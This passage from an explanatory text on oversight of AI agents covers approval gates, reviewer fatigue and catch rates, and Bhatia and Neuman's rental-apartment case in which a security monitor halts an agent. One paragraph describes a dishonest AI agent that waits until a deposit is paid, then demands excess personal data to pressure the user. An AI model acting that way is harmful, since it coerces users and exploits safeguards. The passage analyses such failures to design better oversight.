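If a heavy workload tires reviewers, a stricter gate can let more harm through. Suppose a gate with θ = 0.5 sends a reviewer 200 actions a day, four of them bad, and the tired reviewer catches only half of the bad ones, so two get through. With θ = 0.4, the gate sends 50 actions, three of them bad, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the bad ones. On average, 0.3 bad actions get past the reviewer and the fourth passes without review, for a total of 1.3 a day. These rates are invented, but an organization could estimate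 its reviewers' catch rates by planting bad requests among the real ones.

Reviewer fatigue also distorts the evidence for changing a threshold. If reviewers approve 99 percent of what the gate refuses, the gate may be far too strict, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A team that looks only at the approval rate would lower θ in both cases. The team can distinguish these cases by asking people outside the daily workflow to judge a sample, as ClinGuard does.

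#### When a correct refusal leaves the user worse off

In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an AI assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed, and to send only the documents the application requires. It pays the deposit. The letting agency's own AI agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit and the apartment and gets a generic error message.

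Bhatia and Neuman note that the deposit normally comes before the check of document requirements because it takes the apartment off the market, which makes it hard to solve the problem by reversing the order. They propose that each permission should include instructions for undoing its effects, such as canceling a pending charge. Nothing can undo a forfeited deposit, so the system should explain the situation before it stops and let the user choose which loss to accept.

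Letting the user decide is reasonable here because both the money and the data belong to the user. The requester and the approver can be the same person when nobody else bears the risk. The company bears the risk of the supplier payment, so an employee in a hurry shouldn't be able to make the same choice alone. A dishonest agent could also exploit the proposal by waiting until the user has paid the deposit and then demanding more data, counting on the user to give in to save the deposit. A gate that offers the choice should therefore show the user that the demand broke the agreed limits and record which agent made it.

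Bhatia and Neuman warn that their own remedy, making mistakes easy to undo, may lead developers to lower thresholds to spare users from prompts, in which case agents will guess more often. They suggest permanently counting every reversal against the agent that caused it, much as aviation safety programs record near misses. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this shift toward riskier behavior in AI agents and that researchers still dispute it in road safety, where the idea is best known.
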